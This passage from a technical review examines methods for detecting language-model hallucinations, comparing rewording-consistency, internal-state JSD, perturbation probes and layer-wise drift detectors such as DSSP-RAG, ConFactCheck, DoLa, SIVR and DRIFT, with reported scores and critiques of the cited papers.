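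Bad rewordings probably caused part of that fall in accuracy, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. In one of their examples, the original question asks which part of the digestive system first causes chemical changes to food. The right option is saliva in the mouth, and two wrong options begin with "enzymes". The longer rewording asks which organ starts the changes "through enzyme secretion", which steers the model towards the wrong options. A detector could avoid the loss of accuracy by keeping the original answer and using the rewordings only to check it, but the reported scores are for the majority answer.

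The theory also doesn't explain why agreement had a higher AUROC than the model's own output probabilities in all nine combinations of model and test, for instance 0.847 against 0.741 on ARC-Challenge with Mistral-7B. If s were the same for every question, tempering would change the confidence values but not their order, so the AUROC would stay the same and agreement should do no better than the output probabilities. Perhaps some rewordings spoiled a question and caused scattered errors, which are easy to spot because the answers hardly agree. The Brier score, which penalizes wrong answers as well as misplaced confidence, supports this explanation, because the output probabilities had the better Brier score in seven of the nine combinations.

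Combining rewording with random sampling raised the AUROC on all three tests for Mistral-7B, from 0.60 to at least 0.82 on ARC-Challenge. For Llama-2-13B, however, every type of rewording lowered it on every test. Sampling alone already worked fairly well for Llama-2-13B, with an AUROC of 0.753 on ARC-Challenge, so there was less to gain, and the extra noise may have made detection worse.

### Checking the key facts in an answer

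Comparing whole answers works poorly when each answer is a paragraph with several claims, because two paragraphs can agree on some facts and differ on others. To avoid this, Farquhar and colleagues split GPT-4's biographies into single claims, wrote questions that each claim would answer, and computed semantic entropy over three new answers plus the claim itself.

*Consistency Is the Key* (Gupta, Panicker and colleagues, 2025) describes a leaner version of the idea, called ConFactCheck. It picks out the names, dates and numbers in an answer, and a small model writes a question about each. The language model answers these questions at low temperature, and GPT-4.1-mini judges whether each reply matches the original fact. In the paper's example, a model writes that Argentina won the World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2006. When asked about the years, it answers 1978, 1986 and 2022, so ConFactCheck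 flags the years but not "Argentina" or "World Cup". For facts that match, ConFactCheck also looks at the five most probable tokens for the reply. If their probabilities are nearly equal, the model was probably guessing, and ConFactCheck flags the fact.

The new questions don't have to be equivalent to the user's question, because they aren't rewordings of it. But each one has to make sense on its own, and some don't. For example, one generated question was "Who was the building named after?", with no indication of which building.

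Gupta and colleagues compared ConFactCheck with the older detectors on Llama 3.1 8B. WebQA is a set of short factual questions. The times are averages per item from Natural Questions.

| Detector | Model calls | Seconds | AUC-PR, Natural Questions | AUC-PR, HotpotQA | AUC-PR, WebQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT (prompt version) | 20 | 13.4 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.54 |
| SAC3 (no verifier) | 5 | 15.5 | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
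| ConFactCheck | 3.8 | 9.5 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.66 |

ConFactCheck performs nearly as well as SelfCheckGPT with about a fifth of the calls, and beats it on WebQA. SelfCheckGPT scores higher on the GPT-3 biographies that Manakul and colleagues collected, 0.92 to 0.86. Without its second check, ConFactCheck drops from 0.73 to 0.66 on Natural Questions and from 0.66 to 0.56 on WebQA. That check needs token probabilities, which many commercial models don't provide. The choice of facts seems to matter less, since questions about randomly chosen words did about as well as questions about names and dates.

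In the table, SAC3 loses to SelfCheckGPT on two of the three sets, whereas in Zhang and colleagues' experiments rewording beat resampling. The two studies used different setups, however. Gupta and colleagues gave SAC3 five samples and SelfCheckGPT 20, and the two detectors also compare answers in different ways. A fair test would keep the number of answers and the method of comparison the same and vary only whether the question is reworded. Zhang and colleagues came closer to that, but they used 2023 models and small test sets.

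### Changing how the answer begins

Joo, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box Hallucination Detection via Consistency Under the Uncertain Expression*, keep the question the same but supply the first words of the answer. They first get a normal answer, then ask again with an opening for the model to complete, such as "I am not sure but it could be" or "It must be". An NLI classifier then scores how strongly the two answers conflict. The method takes one extra call to the language model.

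An older GPT-3 model answered 346 of 1,000 HotpotQA questions correctly. After "It must be", it kept 82.8% of its true answers but only 32.9% of its false ones, so about 88% of the answers that changed were false. A changed answer is therefore a strong sign of error, but an unchanged answer is only weak evidence of truth, because about 43% of the unchanged answers were also false.

Openings that expressed doubt had similar effects to those that expressed certainty. This suggests that the opening works mainly by disturbing the prompt, as a rewording does, and less by expressing doubt. On the full Natural Questions set, the uncertain opening had an AUROC of 0.741, against 0.681 for SelfCheckGPT's NLI version with eight samples. On HotpotQA, "It must be" reached 0.746, slightly above the 0.739 for the model's own token probabilities, while the uncertain opening reached 0.727. The best opening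 differed between the two sets, and a user wouldn't know in advance which to choose.

The NLI classifier also makes errors. When the model was asked what lies 25 miles south of Groom Lake, it first gave the expected answer, Rachel, Nevada, but with the uncertain opening it said Las Vegas. The classifier rated the two answers as clearly consistent. The detector accepted the true answer only because the classifier missed this contradiction.

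### The cost of repeated queries

Xia and colleagues note that running the language model accounts for most of the computation in consistency methods, because an NLI classifier needs little by comparison. But many detectors also use a language model to compare the answers, and published counts often omit those calls. With ten rewordings, SAC3 needs one call to write them, ten to filter them, ten to answer them and ten to compare the pairs, or 31 beyond the original answer. A verifier adds 11 answers and 11 comparisons, for a total of 53. Resampling ten times with the same kind of comparison takes 20 calls. The additional calls may be why SAC3 was slower than SelfCheckGPT in Gupta and colleagues' measurements despite drawing a quarter as many samples. On Qwen2.5-7B, SAC3 took 29.4 seconds and SelfCheckGPT took 12.2.

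Semantic entropy requires more comparisons when the answers differ more, because each new answer is compared, in both directions, with one member of every existing cluster. Ten answers that all mean the same take 18 entailment checks, while ten that all differ can take up to 90. The questions most likely to produce a warning therefore also need the most checks. Each check is a call to a language model. Farquhar and colleagues chose GPT-3.5 because its judgments agreed well with those of human raters.

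Running the calls in parallel saves time but not money. Using fewer samples saves both, often with little loss in performance. When Manakul and colleagues cut the number of samples from 20 to four, the correlation between SelfCheckGPT's scores and human ratings of whole passages fell only from 0.783 to 0.765. But fewer samples also make the score coarser. With three rewordings, it can take only four values (0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1), so many answers tie and there are few useful thresholds to choose from.

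On some questions, sampling extra answers barely helps to detect false ones. Xia and colleagues drew 20 answers per question from Llama 3.1 8B. Semantic entropy and NLI-based agreement were among the best methods on trivia and school mathematics but did poorly on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions. Discarding the answers with the least agreement didn't make the remaining ones more accurate there. Asking the model in a second turn how confident it was separated true from false answers better, and took only one extra call.

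## Disagreement inside the model between two wordings

Most of the work in answer-level detection is generating extra answers and judging whether they mean the same thing. A detector that compares a model's internal values under two wordings can skip both steps. It might also pick up differences that don't show in the answers. Sui and colleagues built such a detector into DSSP-RAG, their system for answering questions using retrieved documents.

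### How the DSSP-RAG detector works

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) supplies a model with documents from a search before it answers. The documents can correct a mistake, but irrelevant ones can lead the model away from a correct answer. DSSP-RAG therefore tries to retrieve documents only when the model's own knowledge looks unreliable. It checks this in four steps.

1. The model rewords the user's question once, following a prompt that asks for the same meaning and the same number of tokens.
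2. The model processes the original question x and the rewording x̂ separately.
3. At each layer ℓ, the detector takes what Sui and colleagues call the "sampling subspace" for each wording and computes the JSD between the two: d(ℓ) = JSD(s(ℓ | x), s(ℓ | x̂)).
4. If d is below a threshold δ, which they set to 1.0, the model answers from its own knowledge. If d is above δ, the system treats a hallucination as likely and brings in outside documents.

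JSD is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 bit when they share no outcomes. The detector needs no labelled examples of true and false answers, so Sui and colleagues expect it to work on topics that a classifier was not trained on.

Each layer has its own value of d, and Sui and colleagues don't explain how the last step of the procedure turns these values into a single decision. One layer above δ might be enough, or the detector might average the layers or use only some of them.

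DSSP-RAG also uses the JSD values to choose where to add retrieved documents. It merges the documents into the model's computation at the layer where the two wordings differ most. This worked better than using any of the fixed layers that Sui and colleagues tried, the best of which was the 25th. The differences between layers therefore seem to carry some useful information, although this result doesn't show that they can identify false answers.

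### What a sampling subspace might be

JSD compares probability distributions, so a sampling subspace must be a distribution or be convertible into one. Sui and colleagues describe it inconsistently. In the main text, it is a subspace that the input activates in a given layer. Elsewhere they refer to "internal representations", and their mathematical appendix defines the two distributions as those of the model's responses to the two prompts. They give no formula for computing s(ℓ) from a hidden state. The table lists three possible readings, none of which the paper confirms.

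| Possible reading | In its favor | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| The layer-wise distribution over next tokens, as in the logit lens | It gives a probability distribution at every layer | The paper doesn't mention applying the output step early |
| A softmax over the hidden state itself, with each of its numbers treated as a score | It fits the phrase "internal representations" | The numbers in a hidden state aren't alternative outcomes, so their "probabilities" have no clear meaning |
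| The distribution over complete answers | It fits the appendix | It exists only once the model has answered, so it has no value at layer 15 |

The layer-wise distribution seems the most plausible reading, because only it makes d(ℓ) both computable at each layer and easy to interpret. But it doesn't specify which token to use, and the model computes a hidden state for every token in the prompt.

A natural place to compare the two wordings is the last token of the prompt, just before the model starts its answer. Comparing the prompts token by token and averaging the results would work badly, although the requirement that both wordings have the same length suggests this method. The question about the death of Yazid III's father starts with "Where", and its rewording starts with "father". A model will predict very different words after these two openings, whether or not it can answer the question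 correctly. The detector could also compare the tokens of the two answers, but then the prompts wouldn't need to have the same length.

Whether a detector finds a contradiction can depend on which token it reads. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, compared a model's internal representations of contradictory answers that end alike, such as "Paris is the capital." and "Madrid is the capital." Over 1,000 pairs, the average cosine similarity was 0.87, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. They attribute this to the shared ending, which dominates the representation. A detector that reads the end of each answer could therefore miss a plain contradiction. *Shadows in the Attention* (2025), which tracks how hidden states drift as a user adds context, is more explicit about its choice, typically the last token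 in the final layer.

### The two questions behind the curves

Sui and colleagues plot the JSD at each layer for a question that the model could answer and for one that it couldn't. The JSD stays low for the known answer, but for the hallucinated one it rises sharply in the intermediate layers, around 15 to 25, and stays above the threshold. The two Llama models in the study have 32 layers each. This is the pattern we would expect if the argument for rewording is right, but the plot covers only two questions.

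The known question is about Yazid III's father, and its answers are "Damascus" and "Damascus, Syria". The hallucinated one is about the director of *Akcja Pod Arsenałem*. Its answers, "University of Warsaw" and "Poland", differ in level of detail more than they conflict.

That difference in detail could produce the curves by itself. Suppose the detector compares layer-wise distributions just before the first word of each answer. "Damascus" and "Damascus, Syria" start with the same token, so the distributions can be nearly identical. "University" and "Poland" are different tokens, so the JSD should be high in the later layers. But a model that knew the right answer might name the National Film School under one wording and reply "Poland" to the other. Both answers would be true, and the JSD would be just as high. Conversely, "University of Warsaw" and "University of Gdańsk" contradict each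 other but start with the same token, so the JSD could be close to zero.

The example counts against the alternative explanation that bad grammar alone always pushes the JSD over the threshold. Both rewordings have broken grammar ("where did him graduate from?"), yet the JSD rose for only one of them.

Yu and colleagues present a single case that avoids the problem of detail. They compare the log-probabilities of the right answer's token and a particular wrong token at each layer. The late layers move towards the right token under the original question and towards the wrong one under the rewording. This is better evidence that two wordings can lead a model to conflicting answers. However, the comparison requires knowing the right answer beforehand, so it can help explain an error but can't detect one.

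### What removing the detector shows

Sui and colleagues test the detector indirectly, by removing or replacing it and measuring how well the whole system then answers questions with Llama-2-7B on three question sets. One set, 2WikiMultihopQA, requires combining facts from several Wikipedia articles. Answers are scored by exact match (EM), the percentage that match the reference, and F1, which gives partial credit for shared words.

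| Version of DSSP-RAG | HotpotQA EM | HotpotQA F1 | 2Wiki EM | 2Wiki F1 | TriviaQA EM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the JSD detector | 28.5 | 37.7 | 31.6 | 37.6 | 54.5 |
| With no detector | 27.6 | 36.8 | 30.1 | 36.0 | 52.9 |
| With a trained probe instead | 28.6 | 37.1 | 32.1 | 37.7 | 55.4 |
| With the model's stated confidence instead | 27.1 | 36.6 | 29.8 | 36.5 | 52.7 |

Removing the JSD detector lowers the score by 0.9 to 1.6 points. A trained probe does about as well as the detector, scoring slightly higher in four of the five columns. The detector's result is respectable for a method that needs no labelled answers. Asking the model how confident it is was mostly worse than using no detector.

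The differences are small, though. The HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA tests have 1,000 questions each, so the drops in exact match are net losses of 9 and 15 questions. On TriviaQA, which has 11,313 questions, 1.6 points is about 180 questions and much less likely to be due to chance. But the paper's main results give the full system 55.4 on TriviaQA with the same model, rather than 54.5, so one of the figures may have two digits transposed. If 55.4 is correct, removing the detector lowers the score by 2.5 points, and the trained probe only ties with the detector.

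Sui and colleagues don't report the AUROC, the share of hallucinations the detector caught, or the share of true answers it flagged. Readers can't calculate these from the table either, because the final score also depends on how the documents affect each answer.

Suppose a model answers 300 of 1,000 questions correctly on its own. Retrieving documents would correct 130 of its 700 false answers and spoil 30 of its 300 true ones, so retrieving them every time gives 300 + 130 − 30 = 400 correct answers. Suppose the system instead retrieves documents only when a detector flags an answer, and the detector flags all 700 false answers and half of the true ones, including 15 of the 30 that documents would spoil. The system then gets 300 + 130 − 15 = 415 right. It also gets 415 right if the detector flags the same true answers but only the 130 false ones that documents can correct. Both detectors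 add 1.5 percentage points over retrieving every time, although the first catches all of the hallucinations and the second only 19%.

The ablation provides some evidence that the detector beats chance. In the same example, retrieving documents for a random half of the questions would give about 350 correct answers, which is worse than always retrieving them. When documents help on balance, a detector improves the score only if it chooses fairly well which questions to exempt from retrieval.

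### Disturbing the model without rewording the question

Rewording the prompt is one way to test whether an internal state is stable. Other researchers add irrelevant text or alter the hidden states directly, and they don't all agree that the stable answer is the true one.

Luo, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Shaking to Reveal*, assume the opposite and treat a large change in the model's hidden state as a sign of truth. They keep the question and answer fixed and add a sentence after the answer that changes the tone without contradicting anything. They then ask the model whether the proposed answer is true, and compare a middle-layer hidden state with and without the added sentence. They argue that a model has strong support for a true answer, which the extra text can disrupt, while a false answer has little support to lose.

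Luo and colleagues' detector had a mean AUROC of 0.754 on Llama-3-8B and 0.727 on Qwen2.5-7B over four question sets. The best of the 12 other detectors they tried averaged 0.717 and 0.691. Much of this performance comes from training. One small network adjusts the vectors of the added sentence, so that it is no longer ordinary text, and another transforms the hidden states before they are compared. Luo and colleagues train both on 100 labelled answers to make the states of true answers move apart and those of false answers stay together. Without the network that transforms the hidden states, the average on Llama-3-8B falls to 0.658. The results therefore show that training can make the states of true answers move more than those of false answers, but they are weaker evidence that this happens without training.

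This doesn't contradict Sui and colleagues outright, because rewording a question before the model answers is a different disturbance from adding text after a fixed answer. But it does mean that a large internal change can point to a true answer or a false one, and researchers have to establish which for each kind of disturbance.

Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Confidence by Probing Perturbed Representation Stability*, leave the text alone. For each token of an answer, they take the final hidden state h and find the direction u in which the token's probability falls fastest. They then compute the output for

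h + εu, with ε = 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20.

A classifier predicts whether the answer is correct using these results, which include how far h must move before another token becomes the most probable. Khanmohammadi and colleagues tested this on four models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, using three versions of MMLU, a broad test of academic and professional knowledge. On average, AUROC was 6 points higher than with the strongest earlier method, and calibration error was about 55% lower. However, they change h after the last layer, so the change affects only the output step. Their method measures how stable the most probable token is under one wording, and a different wording might still lead the model to another token.

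### Lyapunov probes

Luan, Li and colleagues (2026) disturb both the text and the hidden states in *Lyapunov Probes for Hallucination Detection in Large Foundation Models*. The title refers to Aleksandr Lyapunov, whose mathematical theory describes whether a system stays near a resting point after a small push. Luan and colleagues suggest that a model's factual knowledge lies in stable regions of its internal space, that questions it can recognize as beyond its knowledge lie in another stable region, and that hallucinations arise at the unstable boundary between them. Learned falsehoods don't fit this account because they can also be stable.

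Luan and colleagues alter the text by replacing words with others of the same grammatical class, inserting random tokens and rearranging the sentence. They alter the hidden states by adding Gaussian noise (small random numbers). Unlike ordinary rewording, the text changes can alter the meaning. For example, replacing one noun with another could turn a question about France's capital into one about its currency. They accept that some of their changes affect what is true.

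The probe reads the hidden states from three layers, together with a number δ that represents the size of the disturbance. (This δ has nothing to do with the threshold in DSSP-RAG.) If h is the original state and h′ the disturbed one, then

δ = 1 − cos(h, h′).

The probe's output, V, is its confidence that the model can answer correctly. Training minimizes

L = L_BCE + λ · max(0, ∂V/∂δ), averaged over the training examples,

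where L_BCE is the usual loss for a yes-or-no classifier and λ is a weight. The second term is a penalty that applies whenever confidence would rise as the disturbance grows.

Luan and colleagues report AUC-PR, so their scores aren't comparable with AUROC. These are the results on TriviaQA:

| Model | Ordinary probe | Lyapunov probe | Without disturbed data | Without the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
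| Llama-2-7B | 0.760 | 0.831 | 0.824 | 0.781 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.788 | 0.865 | 0.824 | 0.829 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.745 | 0.795 | 0.799 | 0.742 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.633 | 0.655 | 0.657 | 0.625 |

The Lyapunov probe beats the ordinary probe on all four models, but the disturbances seem to contribute little. Leaving them out of the training data lowers performance by 4.1 points on Llama-3-8B and 0.7 on Llama-2-7B, while the other two models do slightly better without them. (The paper's text describes losses of 2 to 4 points, which doesn't match its table.) The penalty matters more, since removing it lowers performance by 3 to 5 points on every model.

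Luan and colleagues also show that the probe's confidence falls smoothly as the disturbance δ grows, for example from 0.69 to 0.48 on Llama-3-8B, and take this as confirmation of the theory. But the probe receives δ as an input, and training penalizes it if its confidence rises with δ. It could avoid the penalty by lowering its confidence whenever δ is larger, without responding to any instability in the hidden states. The smooth decline therefore shows that the training worked, but it doesn't confirm the theory.

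The gains are also uneven. On MMLU, the Lyapunov probe beats the ordinary probe by less than one point for every model. When Luan and colleagues trained it on TriviaQA and tested it on two other question sets, it scored 5 to 21 points lower than a probe trained on the same set it was tested on. An unsupervised detector like the one in DSSP-RAG would be attractive if it avoided this loss, but finding out would require testing its detection rate directly.

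### Arguments for and against looking inside

The main argument for comparing a model's internal states is that they can differ greatly even when its answers are identical. Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Representations*, found this in models that answer questions about images. They altered the images instead of the questions, for instance by shifting them or placing text on top. Models often kept their answers while their hidden states changed substantially. In Qwen3-VL-2B, the average cosine similarity between the old and new states was about 0.99 when an image was shifted, but 0.866 when text was added. A detector that compares only answers would treat all the unchanged answers as equally stable.

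These results suggest a useful baseline, though they don't establish that the internal change is a sign of error. Wani and colleagues compare the change with the distance between unrelated images, and in their smallest model, the change caused by added text came close to that distance. A similar check on DSSP-RAG would measure the JSD between unrelated questions, and between many rewordings of questions that the model reliably answers correctly. Without such figures, it is hard to tell whether a given JSD is large. *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (2026) reports that pairs of runs diverged 35% of the time from random sampling alone, and recommends that detectors subtract a measured baseline of this kind.

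Internal comparison can also take little compute. If the detector reads the model's internal state at the last token of the prompt, it needs only one generated rewording and one pass through the model for each wording. It doesn't need extra answers or a second model to compare them, and it can produce a result before the model starts to answer.

Hidden states reflect grammar and word order as well as facts. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) trained probes on ten models to separate true statements from false ones. They altered the statements with typos, translation or unusual word order, and trained new probes on the altered versions. On simple statements, probes for Llama-3.1-8B started with an AUROC of at least 0.96, but they separated true from false less well as the text became less like ordinary writing. The decline was about as fast for MMLU questions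 that the model answered correctly as for the full set. A known fact can therefore have an unstable internal representation, which would cause false alarms even if the answer never changed.

Haller and colleagues didn't test natural rewordings, because it is hard to produce them automatically without changing the meaning. But one of their alterations rearranges sentences to sound like Yoda from *Star Wars*, and "father of Yazid III, where was place of death of him?" is worded similarly. More natural rewordings would probably disturb the hidden states less.

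Ignoring the early layers may also help. *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior* (2026) models how a prompt changes hidden states and finds that a reworded prompt mostly produces the same change, except in the earliest layers. In LLaVA, a model that handles images and text, the match is close mainly in the deeper layers. This gives some support to Sui and colleagues' choice of layers 15 to 25. But they acknowledge that intermediate layers often encode grammatical structure, which varies between wordings even when the model isn't hallucinating.

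The most practical obstacle to using the DSSP-RAG detector is that users of closed commercial models can't read the hidden states it needs. *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) works around this by running the question, source documents and finished response through a separate open model, the observer. A probe on the observer's hidden states then estimates whether the documents support the response. After training on 15,090 labelled responses, the probe had an AUROC of 0.879 to 0.894, depending on the observer, on responses from six models that included GPT-4.

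The observer's hidden states can show that a response goes beyond its sources, but they don't record how the original model would have reacted to another wording. Running both wordings through the observer would measure the observer's own stability. Even with full access to a model, details of the setup can affect the results. When Rathmayr and colleagues accidentally ran an observer at a different numerical precision from the one used in training, the AUROC fell by 0.02 to 0.16.

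## Change from layer to layer within a single prompt

A faulty rewording can make the DSSP-RAG detector compare two different questions. Other detectors avoid that risk by using a single prompt. They measure how much the model's hidden states, or the distributions computed from them at each layer, change from one layer to another.

### Comparing layers instead of wordings

The grid below has two rows, one per wording, and three columns, one per selected layer of a 32-layer model. Each cell represents the hidden state at the prompt's last token, or the distribution read from it.

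| Wording | Layer 10 | Layer 20 | Layer 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Who wrote *Emma*?" | A10 | A20 | A32 |
| "Who is the author of *Emma*?" | B10 | B20 | B32 |

The DSSP-RAG detector compares cells within a column, such as A20 with B20. A detector that measures change between layers compares cells within a row, such as A10 with A20, so it doesn't need the second row.

Either difference can be large while the other is zero. Suppose "Austen" and "Brontë" are the only candidate tokens. If "Austen" has probability 0.5 at layer 20 and 0.9 at layer 32 under both wordings, the JSD is 0 between the wordings at each layer but about 0.15 bits between the two layers. If "Austen" instead has probability 0.9 at both layers under the first wording and 0.1 at both layers under the second, the JSD is 0 between the layers and about 0.53 bits between the wordings.

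When a model knows an answer, rewording the prompt should ideally not change it, but there is no ideal amount of change between layers. Using the tuned lens, Gupta and colleagues found that later layers overturn most of the first layer's predictions, so predictions change a good deal whether the answer is true or false. Researchers therefore have to find out how much change is usual and whether false answers involve more or less of it.

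### DoLa uses the change to choose words

*DoLa* (Chuang, Xie and colleagues, 2023), short for "decoding by contrasting layers", is a way of choosing the next token that uses the JSD between layers to make models more truthful. It isn't a detector, because it gives no score for whether an answer is false.

For each new token, DoLa computes the JSD between the last layer's distribution, q_N, and the distribution at each of several earlier layers. It picks the earlier layer M with the largest JSD and gives each token x the score

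log q_N(x) − log q_M(x).

A softmax turns these scores into probabilities. In the paper's example, "Seattle" is about equally probable at every layer, while the right answer, "Olympia", becomes more probable in later layers. If "Seattle" has a probability of 0.5 at both layers and "Olympia" rises from 0.05 to 0.4, ordinary greedy decoding would pick "Seattle". DoLa scores "Seattle" at ln(0.5/0.5) = 0 and "Olympia" at ln(0.4/0.05), about 2.08, so "Olympia" wins with a probability of 0.89. DoLa also excludes any token whose final probability is less than a tenth of the leading token's, because otherwise a token that rose from 0.00001 to 0.001 would score higher than both.

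On four LLaMA models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, DoLa raised the share of TruthfulQA answers that were both true and informative by 12 to 17 percentage points. The smallest model went from 26.9% to 40.8%. The effect was much smaller on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, where the largest model improved from 51.2% to 54.0% and the smallest fell from 10.8% to 10.5%.

Chuang and colleagues chose this design after looking at how predictions of single tokens change across layers. They asked LLaMA-7B who was the first Nigerian to win the Nobel Prize, and when. For "Wole Soyinka" and "1986", the JSD from the last layer stayed high until very late. For words like "was" and "the", and for words copied from the question, it was small from the middle layers on. They suggest that the late layers were adding factual knowledge. The answer is correct, so a detector that treated every large late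 change as a warning would flag correct names and dates too. But the example compares different kinds of words, so it doesn't show whether a false name would have changed more than a true one.

### Detectors that learn from labels what a change means

Dasgupta, Nath and colleagues (2025), in *HALLUSHIFT*, propose that hallucinations stem from a model's internal dynamics, and that an answer often departs subtly from the facts before it turns into misinformation. Their detector, HalluShift, compares each layer with the one two layers later, using cosine similarity and the Wasserstein distance. Cosine similarity measures how much the hidden state has changed direction. The Wasserstein distance is the least probability that must be moved to turn one distribution into another, weighted by how far it moves. Dasgupta and colleagues preferred it to JSD, which reaches its maximum as soon as two distributions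 stop overlapping, however far apart they are.

HalluShift trains a small network on labelled answers to predict errors from these measures combined with features of the output probabilities. Some of its performance may therefore come from the output probabilities, which a detector can use without reading the middle layers.

Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Uncertainty from Sequential Internal Dispersion in Large Language Models*, measure how widely a token's hidden states are spread over all the layers at once. Their detector, SIVR, records three numbers for each token of the answer. The first is the generalized variance, which grows as the hidden states from different layers scatter more widely. The second is the circular variance,

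c = 1 − ‖average of ĥ(ℓ) over all layers‖,

where ĥ(ℓ) is the hidden state at layer ℓ, scaled to length 1. If every layer's vector points the same way, c is 0. For two layers at right angles, c is about 0.29. The third number is the entropy of the next-token distribution.

SIVR then passes the numbers for the whole answer, in order, to a small network trained on labelled answers. The order helps because an error may show up at a single word. In the false answer "Praia is a city in Portugal, not a country", the generalized variance jumps at "Portugal", and an average over the sentence would hide the jump. (Praia is the capital of Cape Verde.)

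On Llama-3.1-8B, SIVR had an AUROC of 0.895 on TriviaQA and 0.878 on SciQ, a set of science questions, compared with 0.817 and 0.790 for semantic entropy. SAPLMA, a simpler probe that reads hidden states directly, is a fairer comparison because it also learns from labels. It had 0.837 and 0.874, so the spread across layers added almost nothing on SciQ. On MMLU, SIVR's AUROC was only 0.641, and it fell to 0.509 with the smaller Llama-3.2-3B, barely better than guessing.

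A labelled probe may not need to compare layers. Despite its subtitle, "Detecting Representational Inconsistencies for Factual Truthfulness", *DRIFT* (Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses a probe that reads the hidden states of one intermediate layer. In the grid, it would use only A20. (A different detector, also called DRIFT, in *PARALLAX* (2026) does compare layers.) Bhatnagar and colleagues suggest that the middle layers hold information about the model's confidence, and that the last few layers discard it because predicting the next token doesn't require it.

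The probe is trained on the model's answers to questions from standard test sets, with GPT-4o judging each answer against the reference. It can estimate from the question alone whether the model will answer correctly. This adds less than 0.1% to the computation needed to generate one token, and a system can use the estimate to send a risky question to a stronger model before the first model starts answering. The probe is more accurate when it also reads the answer, but the warning then comes later. The ranges below cover four question sets and were measured on Qwen2.5-7B.

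| Detector | Lowest AUROC | Highest AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| DRIFT, question only | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| DRIFT, question and answer | 0.87 | 0.94 |

Across three models and four question sets, DRIFT had the best score in 10 of 12 combinations. Its largest reported gain, 13 points, is over HaloScope, an earlier detector that also reads hidden states, when both are given only the question. That gain is less impressive because HaloScope scored 0.858 on the same question set when it was given the answer, against 0.833 for DRIFT with the question alone. Two of HaloScope's scores are also identical to the second decimal for Qwen and Google's Gemma 3, which suggests a copying error. One of DRIFT's 10 wins beats one of those scores by only 0.2 points.

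Bhatnagar and colleagues also trained the probe on one question set and tested it on others, always using layer 19 of Qwen2.5-7B. Most scores were between 0.72 and 0.88 for the question alone, and between 0.75 and 0.93 with the answer included. These results are encouraging for a detector trained on labels, although all four sets contain fairly short questions with reference answers.

### Adding a passage instead of changing the wording

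*Detecting LLM Hallucination Through Layer-wise Information Deficiency* (Kim, Lamb and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for finding questions that a supplied passage doesn't answer. The method runs each question with and without the passage and compares the two runs at every layer. If the grid's second row held the question without its passage, the method would compare cells within a column, as DSSP-RAG does.

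At each layer ℓ, they apply the output step early and compute H(ℓ), the average of −log₂ p over the question's own tokens. This is the number of bits of surprise per token. The layer-wise usable information is then

LI = Σ [H(ℓ | no passage) − H(ℓ | passage)], summed over all layers.

If the question's tokens average 6 bits at some layer without the passage and 4.5 bits with it, that layer contributes 1.5 bits. If the passage makes the question harder to predict, the contribution is negative. A low total suggests that the passage has little to do with the question, so any answer the model gives may be unsupported. The method needs no training or labels. The run without the passage is short, so the method takes only 1.01 to 1.16 times as much computation as a single run.

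The score depends heavily on the instruction given with the question. One test passage is about a fish named Asta. With no instruction, the answerable question "What was the name of the fish?" had an LI of −6.8 and the unanswerable "Were they excited?" had an LI of −7.7. With the instruction "Is this answerable?", the scores were 0.2 and −0.4. Adding the instruction raised both scores by about 7, while the two questions differed by less than 1 in both cases.

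Asking whether the question was answerable was the most relevant instruction, but it separated answerable from unanswerable questions less well than asking "Do you like your answer?" Averaged over 100 examples, it gave 0.322 for answerable questions and 0.321 for unanswerable ones, while "Do you like your answer?" gave 0.161 and −0.023.

Kim, Lamb and colleagues argue that a detector should add up all the layers, because single layers are unreliable. On SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, LI classified 74.8% of questions correctly without an instruction, compared with 51.8% for a probe on the last layer and 26.1% for one on the first layer. If the first-layer figure is an accuracy on a yes-or-no task, as the paper states, reversing each verdict would make that probe right 73.9% of the time. On Natural Questions, the same reversal would raise the first-layer probe's accuracy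 from 17.0% to 83.0%, well above LI's 55.9%. Either these figures measure something other than accuracy, or the first layer contains a strong signal and the probe's verdicts are reversed.

### Reading weak change as a warning

Ding, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *D2HScore*, expect a true answer to develop as it passes through the layers and a hallucinated one to stagnate. Their method uses no labels. Its first part, the drift score, is

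(1 / (L − 1)) · Σ ‖h̄(ℓ+1) − h̄(ℓ)‖,

where L is the number of layers and h̄(ℓ) is the average hidden state at layer ℓ of the tokens that receive the most attention from the last token. The second part, dispersion, measures how far the answer's tokens lie from their average within each layer. The method scales both to between 0 and 1 and averages them, and a low result counts as a warning. The scaling must take its range from somewhere, presumably from other answers, so a user couldn't score one answer in isolation.

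These are the AUROCs on Belebele, a reading comprehension test. The entropy column shows how well the model's output probabilities do by themselves.

| Model | Entropy | Drift | Dispersion | Drift and dispersion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.435 | 0.716 | 0.643 | 0.722 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 0.461 | 0.598 | 0.583 | 0.613 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.644 | 0.793 | 0.766 | 0.810 |
| DeepSeek-distilled Llama-8B | 0.933 | 0.948 | 0.961 | 0.985 |

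Weak drift was a sign of error in all four models, but its usefulness varied a great deal. The last row may be weak evidence about hallucination, since even plain entropy reaches 0.933 there. The DeepSeek model writes long chains of reasoning, and Ding and colleagues cut every response off at 1,024 tokens. An unfinished response would count as wrong because it has no final answer, so a detector might be recognizing unfinished responses rather than false ones.

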